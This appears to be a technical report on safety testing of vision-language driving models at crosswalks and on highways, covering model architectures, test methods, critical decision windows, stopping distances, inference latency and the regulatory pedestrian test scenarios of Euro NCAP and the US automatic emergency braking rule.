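# Testing the Safety of Vision-Language Driving Systems at Crosswalks and on Highways

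## What is a vision-language driving system, and how is one tested?

A vision-language driving system is an automated driving or driver-assistance system in which a neural network that handles both images and text helps decide how the vehicle moves. Its core is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text, as chatbots that accept photographs do. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that developers have extended to produce driving actions or a planned path. A "driving model" is a VLM or VLA that drives a vehicle or advises on driving, and the "ego vehicle" is the vehicle it drives or advises.

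### From camera image to planned path

Suppose the ego vehicle's front camera takes a picture as the vehicle approaches a crosswalk and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip maker NVIDIA about a VLA of the same name, gives enough detail to follow that picture through to a planned path.

The first component, the vision encoder, cuts the image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Alpamayo-R1 then halves the resolution in both directions, so an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 16 × 10 = 160 tokens, the units that a language model works on. Each token stands for a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and in a wide-angle image a pedestrian far down the road can be smaller than that. Developers try to keep the number of tokens low because autonomous vehicles often carry six to ten cameras, and thousands of tokens per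 moment would make the model too slow to drive. An alternative encoder that merges the camera images before making tokens needs only 288 per moment, however many cameras there are.

The language model receives the image tokens, the vehicle's recent motion and, optionally, a text instruction. It generates its output one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. It first produces a reasoning trace, which is text about the scene, and then the action. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on traces in a fixed format called a Chain of Causation. Each trace contains at most one decision about speed and at most one about steering, both from a closed list, plus the observed facts that led to them. For the pedestrian, the matching decision is "yield", which means slowing or stopping to give priority to particular road users. A good trace would be roughly "yield to the pedestrian entering the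 crosswalk".

After the trace, designs differ. Some models stop at a text recommendation such as "turn left", which other software has to parse into a command, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, explain. Alpamayo-R1 instead has a separate action component. This component starts from random noise and refines it into 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a path curvature for every tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion converts the pairs into a trajectory, the path and speeds for the next 6.4 seconds. For speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ the rule is

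$$v^{i+1} = v^i + a^i\,\Delta T, \qquad \Delta T = 0.1\ \text{s}.$$

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and every planned acceleration is −3 m/s², it slows by 0.3 m/s per step and stops after 40 steps, having travelled 24 metres.

Developers would like to treat the trace as an account of the action, so it matters what the action component takes as input. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo's action component draws on the language model's stored internal state at every layer. That state covers the images as well as the written trace, so information about the pedestrian can reach the trajectory without passing through the words. nuVLA, a model that *nuReasoning* (2026) presents alongside a driving dataset, separates the trace from the action further. Its action component receives the states computed from the images and the instruction, plus the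 vehicle's motion, but not the trace.

### Driving without language

The older design is modular. A perception module finds the pedestrian and estimates her position and speed, a prediction module estimates where she will go in the next few seconds, and a planning module computes a path that avoids her. Engineers can test each module against its own target, but an error in one module can cause errors in the next. If the perception module misses the pedestrian, the planning module computes a path that doesn't account for her. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, discuss redundant sensors and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) as ways to limit this problem.

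An end-to-end network without language goes straight from camera images to a trajectory. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes one with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. The network trains on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day and scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator, so a driving system does not need language to score well. Networks of this type are known to have the copycat problem. In ordinary driving, the current speed predicts most of the car's motion over the next few seconds, so a network can reduce its training error by learning to hold its speed, and then it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To counter this, KE:SAI trains the network in stages and withholds the speed input at first.

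### Why developers add language, and what can go wrong

Developers add language models to driving systems mainly to handle rare situations, because these models have learned things about the world that seldom appear in driving recordings. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but a VLM can indicate that the car should turn around. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% more accurate planning on difficult cases than a comparable model that outputs only a trajectory, and 25% fewer close encounters in simulation, though neither figure is a collision rate.

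Developers also want explanations. According to NVIDIA, an engineer who can compare the trace with the trajectory has a better chance of working out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action.

That only works if the trace is sound, and many of the traces available for training are not. *Alpamayo-R1* shows examples from existing datasets that advise caution without naming a decision, give sunny weather as a reason for driving straight on, or contradict what the vehicle did. Some cite events that had not happened yet, because the annotators had watched the whole clip. Trained models have related faults. *GRAVA* (2026) describes their reasoning as often weakly tied to the physical scene and inconsistently connected to what the vehicle then does. At the crosswalk, a trace might describe a pedestrian who is not there or leave out one who is. The trace might also be correct but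 be followed by a trajectory that does not slow down. This is a real possibility, since *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found nearly identical trajectories after contradictory traces, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the stated direction of a manoeuvre did not reliably predict the planned direction.

Writing text also takes time. In road tests, NVIDIA measured a delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1, and a car at 30 m/s travels about three metres in that time. A larger model or a longer trace would increase the delay unless faster hardware offset it.

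### Driving, advising and describing

Language models play three different roles in these systems, and a test result means something different in each.

A model that drives produces the trajectory or the steering and braking commands itself. If its plan is unsafe, only a downstream safeguard can stop the vehicle from following it.

An advisory model passes a decision or a hint to a planner, which computes the path. Hu and colleagues call this a dual system. The design is attractive because the planner can enforce physical limits and safety constraints, which can stop a bad recommendation from becoming a bad manoeuvre. However, good advice does not help if the planner overrides it.

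Some VLMs only describe scenes. They answer questions, label recordings or grade another model's output. Their mistakes affect driving indirectly, through the training data and evaluations that rely on them.

Alpamayo 2 Super can play all three roles. NVIDIA released its weights on 4 August 2026, according to the company's *LLM Info*. The model has 34 billion parameters, 32 billion in the language model and 2 billion in the action component, and takes images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA lists its outputs as trajectories, reasoning traces, short decisions such as "yield" or "stop" that a separate planner can use, answers to questions about the scene, and labels for training data. NVIDIA proposes it mainly as a teacher for distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to reproduce its behaviour and run that smaller model in the car. Testing Alpamayo 2 Super is therefore not the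 same as testing the model a manufacturer eventually installs.

Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 170 million miles with riders and no human driver by the end of 2025. In the architecture that Waymo presented in 2026, a fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a "Driving VLM" interprets unusual scenes. Both send their output to another network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. The VLM's role is closest to advising, although its advice goes to a learned network rather than a conventional planner. A separate onboard validation layer checks each trajectory. Testing only the VLM would therefore show little about how often the car does something unsafe.

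The Chinese carmaker XPENG has moved away from language in its driving system. XPENG (2026) describes its VLA 2.0 as going directly from vision to action, without first translating the scene into language, to make it more efficient and quicker to respond. The system is still supervised, so a human driver has to watch the road. The company planned to start sending it to customers in March 2026, according to Monika in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. Although the name still contains "language", a tester should not assume that such a system writes a reasoning trace before it acts.

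### How the tests work

A frame is one camera image, or one set of simultaneous images, that a tester queries the model about. Some models also receive a few earlier images with each query. Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, uses images from four moments per camera in its AlpaSim configuration. An approach is one complete run of the ego vehicle towards a hazard. At ten queries a second, a six-second approach to the crosswalk produces 60 frames.

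In an open-loop test the input is fixed, usually a recording, and the model's output does not change what it receives next. The tester may ask questions: *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which tests 15 VLMs, bases its open-loop results on 14,000 question-answer pairs about matters such as how far away an object is or what a road user will do next. Or the tester may compare planned trajectories with the path that the human driver took. A common measure is

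$$\text{minADE}_6 = \min_{k=1,\dots,6}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \tau_k(t)-\tau^{*}(t)\rVert,$$

where $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_6$ are six trajectories sampled from the model, $\tau^{*}$ is the recorded path and $T$ is the number of time steps. It is a generous measure, since it scores the best of six trajectories and the vehicle can follow only one. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, but the recording keeps rescuing the model. If the model fails to brake for the pedestrian in one frame, the next frame still shows the view of a human driver who did brake, and the falling speed in the vehicle's motion history gives the right answer away. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, this kind of error measure rewards models for extrapolating the vehicle's own motion.

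In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the vehicle, so a mistake affects what happens next. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a small drift from the lane centre that grows until the vehicle leaves the road. An open-loop test would put the vehicle back in its lane at every frame, which is one reason good open-loop scores do not reliably carry over to closed-loop tests. The drawback of a closed-loop test is that something has to produce the next image after each action.

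One way to test a driving system is in a simulator built like a video game. *DriveHierarchy* uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for the ego vehicle and its cameras, and SUMO, a traffic simulator, for the surrounding vehicles. It runs 100 scenarios, including pedestrian encounters, sudden braking and merging, and multiplies terms for route progress, safety and efficiency into one score. A low score can therefore result from a collision, failure to reach the destination or driving too slowly. Simulators let testers stage dangerous events safely and repeat them exactly, but the images do not look quite real. *LaWanle* excludes CARLA benchmarks because their game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes allow a model to overfit to the simulator. Generative models are another source of images, and Waymo (2026) describes one that produces camera and other sensor data for events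 as rare as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

Reconstructed real scenes are a compromise. Software turns recordings from a real drive into a three-dimensional model of the street, then renders what the cameras would have recorded from wherever the tested model steers the car. NVIDIA's AlpaSim repeatedly renders the images, queries the model and applies the action it returns. The street looks real, but other road users may not react to the car. In the AlpaSim runs of *Lao Siji* (2026), a study that adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, all other road users replay their recorded movements. If the tested model brakes earlier than the original driver did, a replayed car following behind will drive into it. *AETHER* (2026), which introduces a simulator with responsive traffic and pedestrians, finds that replay testing systematically attributes collisions caused by the simulation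 to the tested model. This is a serious flaw in crosswalk tests, where braking early is often the right action.

In a track test, a real vehicle drives on closed ground, with cones or dummies in place of people. The brakes, tyres and computing delay are real and nobody is at risk, but each run takes time and money, so testers do few of them. Published track tests of language models are rare. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers connected leading general-purpose language models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive it round a cone course in a parking lot. The car moved in short lurches. The test is informative about how chatbots steer a car, but it provides almost no evidence about how they respond to pedestrians.

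### A wrong answer, an unsafe plan and a collision

These tests measure three different outcomes: wrong answers, unsafe plans and collisions. A model gives a wrong answer if, for example, it tells a tester that nobody is about to cross while a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. This is an error in text, and the same model may still plan to stop. In the same scene, a trajectory that runs through the crosswalk at unchanged speed is an unsafe plan, whatever the trace contains. The vehicle carries out only the first part of a plan before the next query replaces it, so a later plan can still correct the error, as can an independent safeguard. A collision occurs only if the ego vehicle and the pedestrian reach the same spot at the same moment. That depends on the brakes and the pedestrian's actions as well as the model, and only a closed-loop test or a real vehicle can produce a collision.

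These outcomes are easy to confuse in the published scores for Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA reports 79.2 on LingoQA, which tests answers to questions about driving scenes. It also reports a minADE₆ of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult samples. This score evaluates plans only by their distance from a human's path, so a plan that stops a metre early can score the same as one that stops a metre late, inside the crosswalk. The model's closed-loop score of 1.50 on 913 reconstructed scenes reflects road departures and other incidents as well as collisions, so it is not a collision rate. *LaWanle* gives collision rates for two end-to-end networks without language, UniAD and VAD, which collided in 89% and 93% of runs in reconstructed scenes with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. Those were simulated crashes with vehicles, not pedestrians.

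## When does a driving decision become critical?

For most of a drive, a wrong answer or a poor plan has no consequences, because the road is clear or there is time to correct the mistake. A decision becomes critical when it can still prevent a crash but soon won't be able to. The critical decision window runs from when a hazard can be recognised until no available action can avoid it. Testers have to locate both ends of this window before they can judge how serious a failure on a given frame is.

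When the window starts depends on what the image shows. A pedestrian may stand in full view on the pavement for ten seconds but become a hazard only when she moves towards the road. She may also be in the picture but too small or too dark to identify. Testers need to set the start independently of the tested model. Otherwise, a model that never detected the pedestrian would have no window and could not fail. One option is to use a separate object detector. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, then ran a standard detector on the edited front-camera images. The detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of them.

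The end of the window depends mainly on speed, grip and delay.

### Stopping distance and time to collision

A car that brakes in a straight line needs the distance

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Here $v$ is the speed in m/s, $t$ is the delay in seconds between the camera recording a frame and the brakes acting, and $a$ is the deceleration in m/s². The first term is the distance the car travels at constant speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance, which quadruples when the speed doubles.

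Suppose the delay is 0.5 s and the car brakes at 6 m/s², which is firm but below the 8 m/s² that Theodoridis and colleagues take as the maximum for a passenger car on a dry road. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the car covers 4.2 m during the delay and 5.8 m while braking, about 10 m in total. If a pedestrian becomes recognisable at 30 m, the car can travel another 20 m, which takes about 2.4 s, before it is too late to stop for them.

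At 85 km/h (23.6 m/s), the two terms are 11.8 m and 46.5 m, about 58 m in total. A stationary obstacle that becomes recognisable at 80 m leaves a margin of 22 m, or about 0.9 s at that speed.

If $s$ is the distance at which the hazard becomes recognisable, the length of the window is

$$W = \frac{s-d}{v} = \frac{s}{v} - t - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

Because $t$ includes the model's computing time, the window ends at the last frame from which the car can still stop in time. The brakes act half a second after that frame.

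A tester who queries the model every 0.5 s gets about five frames in the crosswalk window and two in the highway window if the first frame coincides with the moment the hazard becomes recognisable. With unlucky timing, the tester gets only four frames in the crosswalk window and one in the highway window.

The term $s/v$ is the time to collision (TTC), which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to a 1972 paper by Hayward. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, defines it as the time left before the tested vehicle strikes the target if both keep their current speed. If the target is moving in the same direction, $v$ is the difference between the two speeds. A car travelling at 85 km/h, 80 m behind a lorry, has a TTC of 3.4 s if the lorry is stationary and 11.5 s if the lorry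 is moving at 60 km/h.

TTC works well when one vehicle is following another, but less well at a crosswalk. TTC is infinite if the predicted paths do not meet, so for a pedestrian standing at the kerb it can drop from infinity to two seconds with her first step. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, describes TTC as much less valid at intersections for this kind of reason. It also lists an alternative called time to zebra, the time until the vehicle reaches the crosswalk, whatever the pedestrian does.

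### Required deceleration

Required deceleration is the braking that would just prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle at distance $s$, with the delay included, it is

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2\,(s - v\,t)}.$$

The table applies this to the two cases, assuming that the car keeps its speed until the model reacts.

| Time since hazard became recognisable | Crosswalk, 30 km/h: distance left | Required deceleration | Highway, 85 km/h: distance left | Required deceleration |
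|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 30.0 m | 1.3 m/s² | 80.0 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 25.8 m | 1.6 m/s² | 68.2 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 21.7 m | 2.0 m/s² | 56.4 m | 6.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m | 2.6 m/s² | 44.6 m | 8.5 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 13.3 m | 3.8 m/s² | 32.8 m | 13.3 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 9.2 m | 6.9 m/s² | 21.0 m | 30.4 m/s² |

The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the strongest braking available. Once it reaches 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. The highway case starts out about as demanding as the crosswalk case is after two seconds.

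This measure helps show whether the model caused a failure or physics made it unavoidable. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary vehicle in the path of a simulated car. When the car should have braked, the obstacle was 8 to 24 m ahead and stopping required a deceleration of only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², so the car could easily have avoided a collision.

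### Speed, grip and hidden pedestrians

Small changes in conditions can remove the window. If the car in the crosswalk case drives at 50 km/h instead of 30, the window shrinks from 2.4 s to 0.5 s. At 60 km/h the stopping distance is 31 m, so a pedestrian who becomes recognisable at 30 m is too close.

A wet road lowers $a$. If the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the crosswalk window falls modestly to 2.1 s, but the highway window disappears because the car needs 81 m to stop.

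Occlusion reduces $s$. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead, a car at 30 km/h has a window of about a quarter of a second. A tester who samples a frame every half second would miss that window about half the time, so tests with hidden pedestrians need more frequent frames.

### The effect of the model's computing time

Every extra second of computing shortens the window by a second. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed a range of driving models on the same workstation graphics processor, an RTX A6000. Older networks without language took 63 to 85 milliseconds per plan, while the VLAs took between half a second and four seconds.

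Other papers report times on different hardware. GroundAct, the model in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), takes 1.10 s on an A100, including 0.88 s for its underlying VLM. *FactorDrive* (2026) describes a model that reasons in several steps and takes an average of 3.46 s on an H100.

The table shows what would remain of the two windows if inference, the model's own computation, were the only delay.

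| Model | Inference time | GPU | Crosswalk window | Highway window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (no language) | 0.09 s | A6000 | 2.8 s | 1.3 s |
| ReCogDrive | 0.51 s | A6000 | 2.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.96 s | A6000 | 1.9 s | 0.5 s |
| GroundAct | 1.10 s | A100 | 1.8 s | 0.3 s |
| AutoVLA | 1.25 s | A6000 | 1.7 s | 0.2 s |
| FactorDrive | 3.46 s | H100 | none | none |
| Curious-VLA | 4.07 s | A6000 | none | none |

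These times are for research models on general-purpose hardware, and engineering can shorten them considerably. NVIDIA's figure of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in road tests is about a tenth of what Huang and colleagues measured for the later Alpamayo 1.5. A model can also plan before it generates language. The model in *GridDriver* (2026) completes its planning step in 33 milliseconds, then takes about 153 milliseconds to write a one-sentence explanation, but an explanation written after the plan cannot improve it.

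Inference time is also only part of the delay. Huang and colleagues installed several models in a full-size car, including DriveVA, which they class as a world model (a network that learns how scenes develop) rather than a VLA. DriveVA's inference took 1.03 s. Converting and transferring images and waiting for the next image added almost half a second, so a plan was ready 1.50 s after the camera recorded the newest image it used. The car then followed that plan until the next one was ready, so the plan in use was typically based on an image 2.26 s old.

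In the crosswalk case, a delay of 1.03 s would leave a window of 1.9 s, 1.50 s would leave 1.4 s, and 2.26 s would leave 0.6 s. On the highway, a delay of 1.03 s would leave about 0.4 s, and the two longer delays would leave no window. A tester who relied on the inference time would therefore conclude that DriveVA could narrowly stop for the highway obstacle, when in that car it could not.

General-purpose chatbots are slower still. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) reports that, in a cone-course test with a Toyota Corolla, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 4.9 s per command and Claude Fable 5.1 took 22.2 s. At 30 km/h a car covers 41 m in 4.9 s, so it would pass the crosswalk before the command arrived.

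Delay can also cause crashes without a sudden hazard. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that added artificial delay to driving networks. The networks completed at least 92% of routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but with a 200-millisecond delay they completed at most 8% and collided on 83 to 100% of routes.

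In the road tests by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, a camera network called LTF completed every trip with an extra second of delay, and the safety driver had to take over only when the extra delay was two seconds. That car travelled at no more than 4 m/s (14 km/h) and could follow an old plan using fresh data on its own position. Fresh position data makes delay less harmful on an ordinary route, but it does not help with a new hazard, because a plan based on an image from before the pedestrian stepped out does not account for her.

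### The last moment to steer

A car that can no longer stop may still be able to steer around the hazard. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* therefore defines a separate deadline for each manoeuvre, such as "time to brake" and "time to steer", and calls the latest the "time to react".

A car with constant sideways acceleration $a_y$ takes $\sqrt{2y/a_y}$ seconds to move sideways by a distance $y$. A shift of 2 m at 4 m/s² takes one second at any speed. Braking with constant deceleration $a$ has to begin $v/(2a)$ seconds before the collision, which is 0.7 s at 30 km/h and 2.0 s at 85 km/h. With these values, steering can start later than braking and still avoid the collision only above about 43 km/h. On the highway, a free lane beside the car would extend the window from 0.9 s to 1.9 s. The calculation is optimistic because it ignores the time the steering takes to respond.

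Choosing the wrong manoeuvre can cause a crash. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a computer model of human drivers. In one simulated run, the modelled driver braked too late to avoid a collision, but could have avoided it by swerving more sharply at the first chance to re-plan.

The deadline is different again when a car drifts towards a barrier. A car travelling at 85 km/h, one metre from a concrete barrier and heading two degrees towards it, closes the gap at 0.8 m/s and touches the barrier after 1.2 s. Steering away at 4 m/s² stops the sideways motion within 9 cm. With a half-second delay, the last frame that leaves time to avoid contact therefore comes about 0.6 s before the car would hit. Braking in a straight line would not prevent the impact, because the car reaches the barrier after 29 m and needs 46 m to stop.

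The window also starts at a different point. The barrier may have been in view for several kilometres, but it becomes a hazard only when the car's path begins to lead into it. If a model recommends a turn towards the barrier, it creates the hazard itself. How long the car then has to avoid the barrier depends on how sharply it turns.

### Ways to set the window

The simplest method is to score frames between fixed distances. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 30 m and 10 m for a crosswalk approach at 30 km/h and 80 m for a highway at 85 km/h, with a frame every half second. Fixed distances are easy to reproduce. The 10 m mark happens to match the stopping distance in the worked case, but it would not match at another speed or with a slower model.

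A fixed look-ahead time, such as two seconds before the collision, only partly accounts for speed. The last useful frame comes $t + v/(2a)$ seconds before the collision, which is 1.2 s in the crosswalk case and 2.5 s in the highway case. A model tested at two seconds could therefore still brake in time at the crosswalk but not on the highway.

In braking tests, required deceleration is a better way to set the end of the window, because it combines speed, distance and delay in a single number that means the same in every scenario. Testers have to know the exact positions and choose a braking limit, which can determine whether a collision counts as avoidable. At 2.5 s in the crosswalk case, the car needs to brake at 6.9 m/s², so the collision is avoidable if the limit is 8 m/s² but not if it is 6 m/s².

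Regulators already use human response time to answer a different question, whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two reference drivers based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. One brakes at 6 m/s², 0.35 s after the TTC falls below a threshold. The other, the "careful and competent human driver", first releases the accelerator and then increases braking to 7.59 m/s² over roughly 0.6 s.

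Human drivers' response times vary. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a simulator study in which drivers took 0.7 s on average to recognise an obstacle and start steering. They did so 1.21 s before the collision, and the evasive manoeuvre lasted another 1.13 s. Urgency also makes drivers faster. *Analysis of driver reaction to a pedestrian who crosses the road outside designated crosswalks* (Paliotto, Carini and colleagues, 2026) used simulated pedestrians who appeared at either the stopping distance for 50 km/h or the shorter one for 30 km/h. Drivers reacted more slowly and less consistently when the pedestrian appeared at the longer distance.

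Driver models handle this variation in different ways. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes models with a fixed reaction time from those that vary it or draw it at random. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a reference driver who watches the road and responds faster when the conflict develops faster. Waymo sets a quicker response for tests with pedestrians and cyclists than for tests with vehicles, so the standard is stricter for the most vulnerable road users.

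Testers should compare human response time with the system's full delay from camera to brakes. A model that takes 0.5 s for inference looks faster than a driver who takes 0.7 s to respond, but it may well be slower once the car's other delays are included.

### Unavoidable cases and late frames

Testers must flag collisions that no action could have prevented, or the failure rate will count them as the model's failures. Theodoridis and colleagues, who place objects 0.5 to 2.0 s ahead of the car, checked whether braking at up to 8 m/s² could still avoid each one. Braking could not avoid objects 0.5 s ahead in 22% of the samples from one dataset and 28% of those from the other, but it was always sufficient at the longer times. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a car that brakes immediately at 8 m/s² can stop for an object 0.5 s ahead only if it is travelling below 29 km/h. Their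 check allows no time for computing. With a delay of half a second, the car would reach a stationary object 0.5 s ahead before the brakes acted, at any speed.

The same check can also show that a collision was the system's fault. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests in which an automated vehicle had to respond to another vehicle turning right. The automated vehicle braked after 0.2 to 1.2 s in all 210 runs without a collision, but did not brake in the six runs with a collision, even though the required deceleration was within its limits.

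Counting scenes that need no action as successes can make a driving model look safer than it is. Cercola and colleagues stopped a vehicle ahead of the simulated car in 38 scenes. In 14 of them, the car would not have hit the vehicle anyway, because its path was already clear or it never reached the vehicle. The researchers therefore also reported separate results for the 24 scenes that required braking.

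Even within the window, some frames matter more than others. In the first crosswalk frame, a plan can hold speed for another half second and still leave enough room to brake gently. In the fifth frame, the same plan means that the car will hit the pedestrian even if it then brakes at its limit of 6 m/s², unless the pedestrian gets out of the way.

After the window closes, braking can no longer prevent the collision, but it can still reduce the impact speed. If the model first reacts in the sixth frame, the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h instead of 30. If it first reacts in the seventh, half a second later, the impact speed is about 28 km/h. Testers should therefore score these frames by impact speed rather than as safe or unsafe.

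A simple average over all frames hides these differences. If the model answers wrongly in the first two frames of the crosswalk approach, it has three more in which to prompt a stop. On the highway, the window is two frames long, so two wrong answers fill it.

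## Which crosswalk and highway scenarios are used for testing?

The length of the critical decision window depends on speed, distance, grip and visibility, so a tester has to set all of these before querying a model. A scenario specifies them by describing the road, the ego vehicle, the other road users, and how each road user moves during the encounter.

### From a scenario type to a single run

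Engineers usually specify a scenario at three levels. A functional scenario describes a type of situation in plain words, such as "a child walks out from behind a parked car". A logical scenario lists the parameters and their ranges, such as a car speed of 10 to 50 km/h. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to a single value so that a simulator or a track crew can run it. Each execution is called a run and provides one approach.

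The US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which a car brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, includes a hidden-child test specific enough to follow through these levels. The ranges in the table come from the online text of the rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete run |
|---|---|---|
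| Car speed | 10 to 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Child's walking speed | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Child's starting point | 4.0 m to the right of the car's centreline | 4.0 m |
| Parked vehicles | two, at least 2.2 m to the right of the centreline | 2.2 m |
| Gap between the parked vehicles and the child's path | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Impact point if nobody brakes | centre of the car's front | centre |
| Light | daylight, 2,000 lux or more | 10,000 lux |

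The run starts four seconds before the collision that would happen without braking, when the car is 33 m away. The child mannequin needs 2.9 s to walk four metres, so it starts moving when the car is 24 m away. If the camera sits 2 m behind the front bumper, parked vehicles hide the mannequin until it is about 2.3 m from the car's centreline and the car is 14 m away. With the half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking used earlier, the car needs 10 m to stop, which leaves about half a second to decide to brake.

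At 50 km/h the child comes into view when the car is 23 m away, which is also its stopping distance, so the model has no time to respond. Braking at 8 m/s² would give it 0.3 s. Changing one parameter has made the result depend on the tyres, in a test that a reasonably quick model could otherwise pass. These figures treat the child as a point and ignore the chance that she walks clear while the car slows.

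A tester who wants more variety can add parameters. Five car speeds, three walking speeds, three impact points, three positions for the parked vehicles, three light levels, three colours of clothing, a dry or wet road and a car or van as the obstruction give

$$5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 4{,}860$$

concrete scenarios. Adding a version of each without the child, to form counterfactual pairs, makes 9,720. At ten seconds per run, that is 27 hours of simulated driving. Many language models also sample their output at random, so the same input can produce different plans. Five repeats of everything would bring the total to 48,600 runs.

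Testers can cut the 4,860 combinations to as few as 15 runs that still include every pair of values, such as "50 km/h and dark" or "van and wet road". But some failures occur only when three or more conditions are present at once, and a small selection may never put a fast car, a dark road and a van in the same run.

Software usually assembles the runs. *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, a suite from the University of Waterloo's WISE Lab, builds many of the 2026 Euro NCAP tests from interchangeable parts. A base part defines the map and location, and other parts add the other road users and the tested vehicle's path and speed. The hidden-child test adds parked vehicles to a general pedestrian-crossing scenario.

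### The official pedestrian tests

Euro NCAP rates new cars for buyers, while the US rule sets a legal minimum for most light vehicles built from September 2029. The table compares the US tests with those in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (July 2026 version).

| Situation | Euro NCAP car speed | Euro NCAP light | US car speed | US light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks in from the near side at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | day, night | 10–60 km/h | day, dark |
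| Adult runs in from the far side at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | day, night | 10–60 km/h | day |
| Child comes out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | day, night | 10–50 km/h | day |
| Adult walks along the road ahead at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h (braking), 50–80 km/h (warning) | day, night | 10–65 km/h | day, dark |
| Adult stands in the road | no test | | 10–55 km/h | day, dark |
| Car turns across the path of an adult walking at 5 km/h | 10–25 km/h | day | no test | |

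Under the US criterion, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching the mannequin at any speed the regulator picks within the test range. Euro NCAP gives partial credit in the crossing tests, so a high score there can include low-speed collisions. At a test speed of 60 km/h, a car that stops in time earns the full score for that test point, a car that hits the mannequin at up to 10 km/h earns three quarters, and one that hits it at more than 30 km/h earns nothing. In the turning tests, any contact is a failure.

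Euro NCAP also drives only some of the combinations. Its tables for crossing pedestrians have 156 cells, each combining a car speed, an impact point, and day or night. The manufacturer predicts a result for each cell, and the laboratory checks a random sample, normally 30 across the six crossing tests. If a check does not match the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both. This would be a weak check for a driving model with random output, because five runs per test are too few to reliably detect a failure that happens once in fifty runs.

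Since 2026, Euro NCAP has also used "robustness layers", which are small departures from the standard test. The pedestrian may walk 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, approach at an angle, or start 25% closer to the impact point. At 5 km/h, a pedestrian who starts three metres away instead of four reaches that point in 2.2 s instead of 2.9 s. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds clutter, altered obstructions and headlamp glare. The laboratory does not test rain, fog or low sun itself, so the manufacturer supplies data from real driving for those conditions.

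These variations matter because the standard test setting is plain. Euro NCAP requires dry weather and an uncluttered background, with no other vehicles or objects within five metres of the car's path unless the test calls for them. The US rule allows at most two painted lines near the car's path, which rules out zebra stripes, so a car can pass every US pedestrian test without encountering a crosswalk.

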